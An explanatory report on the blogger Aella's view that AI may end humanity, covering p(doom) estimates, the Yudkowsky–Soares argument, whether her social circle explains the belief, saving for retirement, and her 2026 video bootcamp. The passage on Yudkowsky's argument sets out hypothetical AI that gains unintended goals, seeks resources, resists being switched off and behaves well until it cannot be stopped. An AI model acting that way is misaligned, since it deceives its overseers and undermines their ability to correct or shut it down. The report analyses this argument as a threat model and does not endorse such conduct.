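# Aella's belief that AI may end humanity, and how she says it changed her outlook

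## How Aella came to think that AI may end humanity

Aella is the pen name of an American blogger, sex worker and survey researcher, born in 1991 or 1992, who writes the newsletter Knowingless for more than 146,000 subscribers. She often writes about sex and psychology, and often relies on online surveys that she designs and promotes herself. By early 2025 more than 700,000 people had answered her survey on sexual tastes, though respondents leaned white, liberal and college-educated. She grew up in a fundamentalist Christian family in Idaho and was almost entirely homeschooled. Her first published article, written for the blog Friendly Atheist in 2013, described that upbringing and how she left the religion. Two years later she joined the rationalist community, a network of people around the forum LessWrong who study clear reasoning. Many of them worry about AI. She told the podcaster Ben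 Yeoh in November 2021 that someone had kept sending her LessWrong articles, which she put off reading. She said there was "no going back from there" once she started following the links from one article to the next.

Aella now warns in public that advanced AI may kill everyone, and in 2026 she co-founded a bootcamp for video makers to spread the warning to a wider audience. Rationalists were discussing the danger long before most people had heard of it. The best-known person warning about it is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong and founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, would probably kill everyone.

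### What p(doom) measures

Rationalists like to express the belief as a p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. There are no past cases to check such an estimate against. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gives a p(doom) of 10% to 20% and told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

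Two people who give figures may also be estimating different things. One may count only extinction, while the other includes the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control. Some people assume that someone builds superintelligence, while others include the chance that nobody does. Someone who sees an even chance of anyone building superintelligence this century, and a 95% chance that it would then kill everyone, has an overall p(doom) of about 48% for the century. The period matters too, since a constant 10% risk per decade would compound to about 65% over a hundred years.

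Published estimates of the risk range from close to zero to close to one. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* are at the low end. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger for the study, and most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, gives estimates from people at or close to the AI laboratories, and the magazine Arc gives those of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares.

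| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics in the FRI study | 0.12% | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction |
| Concerned experts in the FRI study | 20% | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 |
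| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Above 95% | Doom |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | 99.5% | Doom |

In the 2023 survey, at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to almost three times the median. A p(doom) of 20% is therefore high for the field, though it would be low at MIRI.

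Hubinger's figure drew attention because he leads the alignment team at Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. On September 8, 2026, his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and added his own estimate. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) answered that people who use AI to oppress and kill other people are the greater worry. This disagreement is about who would do the harm, but a p(doom) that includes catastrophes people cause with AI would cover part of what Franzen fears.

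### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case for general readers in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, they believe that OpenAI and its rivals are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. Their argument has four parts, and a reader can accept some without accepting the rest.

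The argument starts from the claim that superintelligence is possible. Human brains are physical objects that evolved under tight limits on size and energy, and there is no obvious reason why the best human thinkers should be as intelligent as a physical system can be. AI may also speed up its own development. Once a system can do the work of AI researchers, it can help build a better system, which can do that work better still, and the process may become too fast for anyone to supervise.

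Intelligence does not guarantee good goals, because a system can be very good at working out how to reach its goal whatever that goal is. Developers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its behavior scores well in training, rather than by writing its goals line by line, and many different goals could produce the same good behavior in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with natural selection, which favored reproduction but produced humans who enjoy sex and invented contraception.

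A strange goal becomes dangerous because an AI can usually achieve more of any goal with more energy, computing power and money, and can't pursue it at all after someone switches it off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The AI could harm people without hating them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described people dying as a side effect of an indifferent AI using the world's resources for its own purposes. Yudkowsky's older version, which Arc reprints, is that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

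The last part is about learning from mistakes. Engineers normally make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. But an AI too weak to take over gives only indirect evidence about one that could, and a capable system with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. The first failure of alignment in a system that powerful might leave nobody able to try again. This is why Soares calls building such a system soon, with anything like present methods, "a death sentence", and why he and his co-author want a worldwide ban on frontier AI research.

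The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, concluded that today's AI could not take over, but the dispute is about future AI. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. In that case, Christiano wrote, "most people could die". This view accepts most of Yudkowsky's reasoning, but "could" expresses much less certainty than 99.5%.

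Much of the room for disagreement comes from the second and fourth parts. One critic of the book gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough, and a 70% chance that researchers solve alignment if ordinary training does not. Catastrophe happens only if all three fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 8%. The critic would lower it further because a failed takeover attempt might alert everyone in time. Soares distrusts this method because few people will call any single step nearly certain, so multiplying enough cautious guesses gives a small number almost regardless of the facts. Six steps at 80% each, for example, give 26%. His objection is reasonable for long chains, but this one has only three steps. Someone who thinks the probability is 95% rather than 8% still has to say which of the three numbers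 is wrong.

### The 2022 essay and what she has said since

Aella published "My attempts to sensemake AI risk" on Knowingless on August 9, 2022. To "sensemake" is roughly to form a working picture from confusing evidence, and "attempts" suggests that she did not consider the matter settled. The essay came out almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and four years before Hubinger's post, so the alarm of 2026 cannot have prompted her interest in the subject.

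The only fact that later accounts repeat from the essay is that she "joined the rationalist community in 2015". They do not repeat a probability, a rule for weighing experts who disagree, or the name of a writer who changed her mind. Yudkowsky is the obvious candidate for such a writer, since she joined the community through LessWrong. Her later work also brought her close to him. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, a 2026 report on her bootcamp, describes Yudkowsky as one of the visiting experts and MIRI as one of the funders. But these ties date from long after the essay, and working with Yudkowsky does not mean that she shares his p(doom).

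Her public statements on the danger are easier to date than to convert into numbers. No percentage from Aella herself was found, for extinction or for anything broader. Nor was a timeline, meaning an estimate of how soon a given level of AI will arrive. What there is, with the undated items placed between the dated ones for convenience:

- August 9, 2022: the Knowingless essay, from which other writers quote no figure.
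- Undated: an episode of the Bridges Podcast with Aella and her business partner Aaron Silverbook. The hosts list "AI destroying the world" among its topics. The phrase is theirs, and it leaves open whether she meant extinction.
- Undated: an interview on Doomscroll, the podcast of Citarella, who lists "the emergence of AI" alongside LessWrong, transhumanism and her evangelical upbringing. The description has no probability in it.
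- April 2026: an interview with The San Francisco Standard about the bootcamp, in which she compared AI to nuclear bombs and said it could be "world-altering".

*Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency*, a blog post by the agency Winsome Marketing, says Aella "rates her worry at nine out of ten". This second-hand rating is the closest thing to a number. The post does not name the interview it draws on, but the subject and the nuclear comparison suggest it is the one in The San Francisco Standard.

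That rating doesn't imply a p(doom) of 90%, because worry depends on how bad an outcome would be, and perhaps how soon it might happen, as well as how likely it is. Axios compares the risk to flying, where almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. A passenger who believed the chance of a crash was 10% could reasonably rate their worry at nine out of ten. Aella's rating is compatible with both Hubinger's estimate and Yudkowsky's, which are very far apart. Winsome Marketing also concludes that she "genuinely believes the timeline is short", but this is the blog's reading of her remarks, and it gives no year.

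"World-altering" is also weaker than "extinction", since nuclear weapons altered the world without ending it. She and her co-founder chose a more direct name for the bootcamp, Plz Don't Kill Us. Her fears plainly include death on a large scale, but it is unclear how likely she thinks that is, and one rating isn't enough to tell whether her estimate has risen or fallen since 2022.

Aella gave one reason for concern in her own words when she told her interviewer that a small number of companies control the technology and that they are "very personally incentivized to not believe that it is a threat". This is an argument about whom to trust, and it does not depend on any of the four parts of Yudkowsky's case. If the people best placed to see the danger also stand to lose most by admitting it, their reassurance should count for less. The argument has some force, but in September 2026 Hubinger,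 who still works at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10%, weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. Money had not stopped him from believing in the threat or saying so, though it may still affect what the company does about it.

### Does her social circle explain the belief?

Aella's argument about incentives also applies to her own side. She learned about AI risk in a community where concern about it is normal and some of the most admired people have devoted their careers to it, so a skeptic can say that she believes AI may end humanity because her friends do.

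The forecaster Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, makes a more substantive version of this criticism. Sempere takes the risk seriously but thinks there is a mistake in treating doom as almost certain, partly because of which arguments people find and pass on. People who find AI risk plausible may spend years refining the case for it, while those who find it silly write one dismissive paragraph and move on. A newcomer then finds dozens of careful arguments for the risk and very few against it, and would have found much the same mix if the danger were small. Evidence should strengthen a belief only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the belief is true than if it is false. The number of good essays on LessWrong should therefore change a reader's mind rather little, though the quality of each argument still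 counts.

Agreement among friends has the same weakness. Ten people agreeing is strong evidence if they reached the conclusion separately, but not much better than one person's opinion if they all took it from the same writer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer, though it has "a central figure", Yudkowsky. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities and lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. Hubinger's estimate is less independent than it looks, because he worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic. Hinton's is a better check, since he came to the subject after decades of university research on neural networks.

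Social pressure can act more directly. Sempere felt that the people around him were pushing him to fully accept Soares's objection to multiplying probabilities, when it seemed to deserve only some weight. Aella's co-founder Ronny Fernandez sees a similar risk in their own program. If the participants think the organizers are cool, he told Transformer, "there's always going to be some incentive to agree". He said he would encourage videos that argue against taking AI risk seriously, but the reporter watched hundreds of the participants' videos and saw none. This is suggestive evidence of social pressure on the participants, but weaker evidence about Aella, whose essay is four years older than the program. She has also broken with a close community's beliefs before, when she left fundamentalist Christianity, although someone who has done that once can still be slow to do it again.

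People who worry about AI reply that skeptics often do not know the arguments, and a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts partly supports them. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, on which the third part of Yudkowsky's case depends, and the least worried were the least familiar with such ideas. The rationalist community may simply have learned these arguments earlier, so that Aella, through LessWrong, came across some that many professionals had never heard. Concern was also common among the experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

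A survey of this kind cannot show whether reading the arguments makes people worry or worried people seek out the arguments. AI safety writers also coined and spread the term "instrumental convergence", so asking whether someone has heard of it partly measures how close that person already is to the AI safety community, and that closeness was the skeptic's original complaint.

The FRI study is a better test, because its skeptics had to engage with the case. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Yet the concerned group's estimate was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The researchers counted this as moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement persists because people have not engaged with or understood each other. The study had only 22 participants, too few to settle who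 is right, and the concerned group had specialist knowledge while most of the skeptics were generalists. But it does count against the idea that unworried people would change their minds if someone explained the argument to them. It counts equally against attributing Aella's belief to her friends, since the concerned experts also spent hours with capable people who disagreed, and they stayed worried.

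## What she says the belief changed in her plans and daily life

In the sources consulted, Aella does not say whether her belief that AI may kill everyone within twenty years has affected her decisions about retirement saving, long commitments or children. She also does not say whether it has led her to try harder to enjoy the present, or whether it makes her sad. She has published a great deal, so she may well have answered these questions elsewhere. Without an early answer to compare with a later one, it is impossible to tell whether her outlook has changed since the 2022 essay.

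The little she has said about her feelings is reported secondhand. Winsome Marketing, the blog that reports her worry as nine out of ten, also says she wants the 2026 bootcamp to produce action rather than anxiety, including calls to elected representatives to show them that the public takes the threat seriously. The blog is paraphrasing what she wants from the program, so this doesn't tell us how she copes with her own worry. Her campaigning is the clearest change in what she does, but it doesn't show whether she is saving for retirement.

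She has discussed other plans in interviews without connecting them to AI. On Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, she said she was starting a research journal for subjects that are hard to study in universities, mainly sex, and had just received some funding for it. The episode page gives no date, but Hsu mentions the November 2022 downfall of the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, so she was planning the journal after she wrote about AI risk. She also hoped scientists would soon learn to make human eggs from skin cells. Parents could then choose among many more embryos, and she thought more "truly brilliant people" might be born, though they would need decades to grow up.

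Her remarks on AI in the same conversation were mundane. She called self-driving cars a "massive help" and expected AI to take over chatting with subscribers on OnlyFans, a site where people pay performers for mostly adult material. None of this conflicts with a high p(doom), because a journal can be useful within a few years and people can hope for a future they think is unlikely.

In Search Engine's *How does a rationalist make a baby?* (September 5, 2025), she talked at length about wanting children and mentioned AI only as one of the subjects on which rationalists disagree. She didn't say that she wants children soon because she expects the world to end, or that wanting them means she doesn't really expect it. Other people have linked AI to their decisions about having children. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he has no second child because his estimate of the chance that advanced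 AI arrives by 2040 rose from 30% to over 70%.

### How a high p(doom) affects savings

The numbers in this example are not Aella's. Suppose one person sees a 50% chance of human extinction within 20 years, another sees a 90% chance, and both assume the risk is the same every year. For the first person, the yearly chance of survival raised to the 20th power must equal 0.5, so it is about 96.6%. For the second, it must equal 0.1, so the yearly chance is about 89.1%.

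| Humanity survives for at least | If extinction within 20 years is 50% likely | If it is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96.6% | 89.1% |
| 5 years | 84.1% | 56.2% |
| 10 years | 70.7% | 31.6% |
| 20 years | 50% | 10% |

Because savings are no use to someone who has died, money set aside for year 20 has half its normal expected value for the first person and a tenth for the second. At 5% a year above inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,650 in 20 years, which is worth about $1,330 on average at a 50% risk and $265 at 90%. To break even, the investment would need to return about 3.5% a year in the first case and 12.2% in the second.

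The first person should not necessarily save half as much, because anyone who survives will have to live on their savings, and money matters more to people who have little of it. In a simple model, a person splits a fixed sum between spending now and spending in year 20, earns no interest, and gets the same benefit from each doubling of their spending. If survival is certain, the best choice is to save half the sum. With a 50% chance of survival, it is to save a third of the sum, so halving the chance of survival cuts saving by only a third. With a 10% chance, it is to save about an eleventh.

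*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* offers a simpler rule. The post, from a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, suggests estimating the chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that remakes the whole economy, will *not* have arrived by retirement, and saving that percentage of the normal amount. Someone who would otherwise save $1,000 a month and thinks there is a 40% chance it won't have arrived by then would save $400. The post adds that a careful person might want to save somewhat more, which the simple model also supports.

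The rule covers transformative AI as a whole because AI could make a pension pointless without causing extinction. Governments might share out the wealth that AI creates, so nobody needs savings. But if AI does every job and governments pay people little or nothing, many people might have only their savings to live on. Someone deciding how much to save therefore needs to consider these outcomes as well as p(doom).

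### Giving up on retirement or keeping ordinary plans

Soares, one of the best-known people warning about AI, told The Atlantic for its August 2025 article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that he had stopped saving for retirement because he did not expect the world to last that long. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also told the magazine that he did not expect humanity to be around by the time he retired. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement from his organization that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

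Soares's choice makes sense given his p(doom) above 95%. If nearly all of that risk comes before he retires, he would save at most 5% of the normal amount under the forum's rule, which may not be worth the trouble. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* describes a workplace where everyone takes the smallest pension allowed, despite government incentives to save more, because they doubt they will need it. The writer spent the next few weeks wondering whether to pay less into a pension too.

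In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues for making ordinary plans. He accepts that spending some money earlier can make sense, but thinks the benefit shrinks quickly as a person spends more. The costs may also come before the catastrophe. In the example above, even someone who sees a 90% chance of extinction within 20 years is more likely than not to be alive in five years, and would still owe any money they had borrowed. Mowshowitz also wants people who hope to reduce the risk to stay healthy, sane and solvent, because they may later get a chance to help. He recommends living a normal life while working on the problem, even if that feels indulgent.

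Another argument for ordinary plans, which the blogger Jeff Kaufman has also made, is that personal choices matter most if the world stays fairly normal. *You will be OK*, written for worried young readers of LessWrong, likewise says that a person can't control the chance X of doom and recommends concentrating on the remaining 1 − X. It points out that a generation of Americans and Russians went about their lives under a real threat of nuclear war.

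This is good advice about what to think about, but not about how much to save. A patient with a 1% chance of reaching 70 would be unwise to save as much as a healthy colleague, even though the money would only matter if the patient lived. The size of X must therefore affect how much people save, and much of the disagreement between Soares and the people who keep paying into their pensions is about X.

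*Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* questions the estimate itself by comparing AI risk with climate change, which many young people mention when asked about having children. It argues that they overestimate the chance that climate change will end the world, because people are very receptive to arguments that the end is near. This is a reason to check a high p(doom) carefully, but it gives little guidance on what to do if the number is still high afterwards. The post also argues only against changing a life plan *totally*, which leaves room for saving somewhat less.

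People can also prepare for both outcomes with little sacrifice. A commenter on *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* agrees that people who expect a shorter life should save less and spend more now, but recommends putting any remaining savings in a Roth account, an American retirement account funded with after-tax income. Savers can generally withdraw what they paid into a Roth IRA at any time, and they owe no tax on investment gains while the money stays there. So even someone certain that the world will end by 2030 would usually have no reason to prefer a taxable account.

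Aella's statements do not show whether she still plans for old age. She has been quoted only on her work plans, such as starting a journal, and people can plan years of work without planning for old age. Soares, for example, was bringing out a book around the time he told The Atlantic that he had stopped saving for retirement.

### Living with the prospect

People with a high p(doom) also disagree about how it should feel. The blogger Ozy, in *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, treats the danger as a much worse version of ordinary mortality. The probability matters to Ozy, who would rather have a 50% chance of missing out on another 47 years than be certain of dying in five. But everyone already lives knowing they will die, possibly early, so the ways people cope with that can help here too.

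One reader replied that this left out what made extinction so bad. The reader had problems to solve and work to write up, and took comfort in thinking that people would remember the work later. Extinction, unlike an ordinary death, would leave no one to remember it. Ozy's approach may therefore work less well for people who care more about things that would normally outlast them.

Others find the prospect makes the present more valuable. A commenter on the pension post wrote that possible doom can paralyze people with fear but can also free them to focus on what matters, as in films where someone rediscovers life after a terminal diagnosis. The commenter thought love of life was a better motive for working on the problem than fear of death.

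Someone with a high p(doom) can still be optimistic about other things. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a 2026 podcast conversation, Shapira calls himself a techno-optimist in the short term, although he thinks doom is as likely as not. He also complains that nobody at AI summits is "appropriately freaked out".

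## The 2026 video bootcamp on AI doom

Aella's main public effort on AI risk is Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long bootcamp for people who make short videos. She founded it with Ronny Fernandez, a rationalist who has worried about AI since about 2011. They ran it in July 2026 at Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley that rationalists use for conferences. Nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, lived there rent-free, but each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by 11:59 pm every day or leave. The videos could be about anything, as long as they were not needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed".

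The organizers had hoped to raise $800,000 and take up to 100 creators. Before the program began, Winsome Marketing reported that the organizers had about 60% of the money, roughly $480,000, from MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Creators were due to get a $2,000 stipend, according to Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow*. Yudkowsky and the video essayist CJ the X visited as mentors, and the musician Grimes joined by video call.

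The Gazetteer article's title refers to a compulsory question on the application form, which asked whether applicants would rather have sex with a dead cow or a live one. An organizer who goes by keltan and works for MIRI told Transformer that the question let people who would hate the atmosphere rule themselves out. Some people who worry about AI begged the founders to remove it, but the founders refused.

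### Why Aella started it

Fernandez writes in *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, on his blog ratorthodox, that as he understands it, Aella was consulting for a more conventional group that warns the public about AI. She watched its staff prepare for an event and, by his account, thought they were doing it badly. In her April 2026 interview with The San Francisco Standard, which Transformer quotes, she similarly said that the year before, she had watched "nerds try to communicate" and found that "they don't know how to talk or get the concepts across".

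In that interview she also compared AI's power to alter the world to that of nuclear weapons, and complained that a few companies control it. If she is right about both, explaining the danger better to researchers won't achieve much. The companies have reasons not to listen, so the pressure has to come from voters and politicians, and short videos reach far more voters than essays on LessWrong.

Winsome Marketing's summary of what appears to be the same interview says that Aella is not saving for retirement, so the statement above that she has not said how the belief affects her plans is wrong. According to the summary, she also said that she was doing more drugs and had "done a lot of grieving in advance". These remarks are secondhand, and the summary leaves out the questions she was answering, but they put her closer to Soares than to people who still save for retirement.

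Fernandez nearly pulled out. Over the weekend of April 10, 2026, a few days before the launch, at least one and possibly two acts of political violence targeted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and his family. Fernandez thought the person behind the first attack had absorbed some ideas much like the ones he was about to promote. He warned Aella that he might quit and try to talk her out of it too, then spent eight hours thinking it over.

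His simple case for going ahead was that companies are racing recklessly to build superintelligence, everyone alive bears the risk, and it is better if more people know. The objection he took most seriously was that skeptics judge a cause by the average argument they hear for it, so many weak videos could make the case look worse. He accepts the logic but thinks a clever reason for not informing people has to be unusually strong to outweigh a simple reason for informing them. That seems a sensible rule in general, but I'm less sure it applies here, because the objection rests on the common experience of being put off a cause by its worst advocates, not on a clever theory.

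### How the organizers expected it to work

Working through a tradeoff finally convinced Fernandez. He considers how many people a video moves to care about the issue and how well it leaves them reasoning. Past a certain point, a creator can only improve one by giving up some of the other. A careful essay for rationalists is near one extreme and an outrage clip is near the other, and he argues that the best target is somewhere between them. He admits that the program will probably miss it in one direction or the other.

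He applies the same thinking to good looks. People are more willing to watch an attractive person make an argument, and more likely to believe it. He is mostly comfortable using the first effect and wants to avoid the second, though a creator can't easily separate the two. He is firmer about other limits, which he set out on ratorthodox. He won't tolerate deliberate deception or incitement to violence, and he would eventually disown a creator who kept making careless errors after he had explained them.

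Aella told her interviewer, "We care about accuracy. I would not just accept anybody." Winsome Marketing objects that accuracy is hard to combine with daily posting. Letting creators choose their subjects helps, because they could post a joke on Tuesday and spend three days checking a video about AI.

That freedom was also central to the plan. Keltan said the creators kept assuming they had to make videos about AI safety, and the organizers kept telling them to "do silly things". The idea was that creators would win an audience by being themselves, and that some of them, after a month among people who worry about AI, would come to care about it too and share that concern with viewers who already trusted them. Tyler Alterman, a participant who used to work in effective altruism, was asked by Transformer's reporter what might happen if someone like the singer Ariana Grande joined the program.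 He thought it would be jarring and would alienate many of her fans.

The organizers also wanted a network. Fernandez expects well-known people to attract other well-known people, and keltan said of the creators whose careers the program helps, "If we ever need to call on them, then we can." This part of the plan can't be judged yet, and it will be hard to judge later, because a creator who never mentions AI might be a failure or a contact the organizers haven't needed.

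Other groups were already paying for videos about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 projects through a digital media program. Some creators who had worked with the AI risk movement mostly posted about other subjects, so Aella's program was not the only one to work with people outside the field. The closest comparison is the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for creators that began in January 2026. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, one of its founders describes an earlier campaign that reached over 2.5 million views through five creators. The founder still concluded that the work was short of talented communicators, a shortage Aella had also complained about.

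### What came of it

The most popular AI video that Transformer describes from the bootcamp, which was called Plz Don't Kill Us, was a TikTok by Avisha NessAiver that passed 6 million views and 800,000 likes. NessAiver was already a skilled science communicator, so the program can take only part of the credit. The video defended AI against a common complaint by correcting false claims about how much water data centers use, and it was not about extinction. Its popularity does support Aella's point about format, since a long essay on the same subject by the blogger Andy Masley got 452 likes.

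Avalon Warren came closer to what the organizers had in mind. She had more than 1.3 million followers across Instagram and TikTok and had mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion. By the end of the month she had made a video about a security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One video doesn't show whether she will keep covering the subject or how her followers reacted.

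Most of the creators did not go viral, and some who did had ignored AI. The most viewed video on the program's feed was a sketch about a woman running to her best friend for a hug.

Keltan hoped that the program would get more views per dollar than advertising. No total has been published, but if advertising cost, for illustration, $5 per thousand views, $480,000 would buy 96 million views. NessAiver's video would account for about a sixteenth of that, and the rest would have to come from the other creators' videos or from videos made later. People probably take more from a video by a creator they already follow than from an advertisement. But views of the best-friend sketch don't help the cause unless its maker later makes videos about AI.

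After the program ended, keltan instead described its main contribution as finding talented people whom nobody had noticed and getting them to work on the problem. Some creators planned to stay in the Bay Area and talked about setting up shared houses. The organizers had not done a full review by early August, though they had added a button to the website for people who wanted to apply next time. The sources consulted contain no later review and no statement by Aella about AI risk from August to December 2026.

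### Grift and propaganda

The program drew criticism when applications opened. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote on X that the inner circle of AI doomerism was "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* reports that he described the outer circle as young people who believed the propaganda and ruined their lives.

"Dark money" normally means political spending by hidden donors, but this program's two main early funders are publicly known. It is less clear who, if anyone, supplied the other 40% of the target. Gazetteer SF says the venue's owners had to pay back $1 million from FTX, the failed crypto exchange, that had gone toward buying the property. As for grift, a free month in Berkeley and $2,000 may appeal to a young creator but won't make anyone rich. Fernandez argues that the cow question and Aella's public sex work make it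 nearly certain that they will never take money from Anthropic, and show that they are not for sale. Andreessen's own venture capital firm had finished an eight-week bootcamp for content creators in San Francisco a couple of weeks before he posted, so his complaint must be about the program's message and who pays for it, rather than about training people to make videos.

More than a dozen participants told Transformer that they had an unusually good time. That doesn't suggest the program ruined their lives, though a month is too short to tell. The informality had risks. Fernandez said the program had no HR department, and he declined to share the conduct policy he had written. At one party during the month, guests from outside the program offered to waterboard volunteers. Nobody was hurt, and Fernandez said the organizers only found out afterwards.

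Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who argues for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, accused "the Doomers" of building "psyop factories", operations that produce propaganda disguised as ordinary people's posts. He predicted mass anxiety more dangerous than AI products themselves. Clarke would side with people like Verdon if forced to choose, but replies that the public finds their enthusiasm unhinged because they show so little concern for the harm AI will do along the way. Clarke's reply explains why Verdon's side is unpopular but doesn't address his point about anxiety.

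Fernandez concedes more to this criticism. He describes himself as a promoter of "a kind of mass moral panic", by which he means any such campaign, whether or not the danger is real, and says that people who promote moral panics have a poor record. He also says that he and Aella would almost certainly switch to arguing for faster development if someone convinced them that society had become too cautious. Verdon's comparison also has a weakness, because it weighs anxiety against the AI products people use now, while Aella fears much more powerful systems. If she is wrong about those systems, the anxiety does harm without any benefit.

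Fernandez said he would encourage dissent, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and found none about the danger, which makes the charge of propaganda harder to dismiss. Posters made at the bootcamp also appeared at a July protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race. The group probably leaned toward Aella's view before it arrived, so nobody had to order participants to agree. She and Fernandez made almost all the admissions decisions, and nearly every participant the reporter spoke to had applied because of her.

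### A manufactured movement without a moral argument

Another charge is astroturfing, or passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous movement. One participant, Camden, conceded that the program "does fit the technical definition". Another, Wyn, answered that artists have always needed resources, and that people connect with good work whoever paid for it. That defense suits music better than political persuasion, because someone who sees 60 creators start to worry about AI in the same month may assume each came to that view independently, when they had been living together at a camp MIRI helped to fund. Naming the funders in each video would solve most of the problem.

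CJ the X, one of the program's own mentors, made the most damaging criticism. CJ had once told people at a MIRI retreat that "everyone hates you guys", and later heard that the rant had inspired the bootcamp, a story Fernandez calls "about 40% true". CJ thinks AI safety advocates look too much like the industry they criticize, and use AI more than anyone else CJ knows. CJ also thinks they offer no moral argument that would move people on the left, who might blame billionaires, or on the right, who might fear for the traditional family. CJ suspects that without one, the program can only reach people who already agree with its founders.

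The organizers deliberately avoided a partisan message and picked participants with a range of politics, because they did not want to polarize the issue. They do use moral language. Fernandez writes that "unaccountable private entities are gambling with all of their lives", and Aella makes a similar complaint about the companies' incentives. CJ doubts that this message addresses what people are already angry about. Becca, an opera singer in the program, felt "the ick" at the July protest and thought it made the campaigners easy to mock. Her friends who have no interest in AI recoil when the subject comes up, and Transformer's reporter suspects that they resent Silicon Valley for pushing into their lives without asking.

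There is some evidence that a broader appeal can work. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a declaration on AI policy that labor unions and a conservative think tank signed, though not all the signers shared the movement's worst fears. The declaration's priorities include keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable.

CJ advises the organizers to lose control of the narrative, but is not convinced "that they're willing to let go of being right". Taking that advice would mean sacrificing some accuracy. For example, one popular grievance against AI is that data centers use up the water supply, but the bootcamp's most successful AI video told millions of people that much of what they had heard about water use was false.
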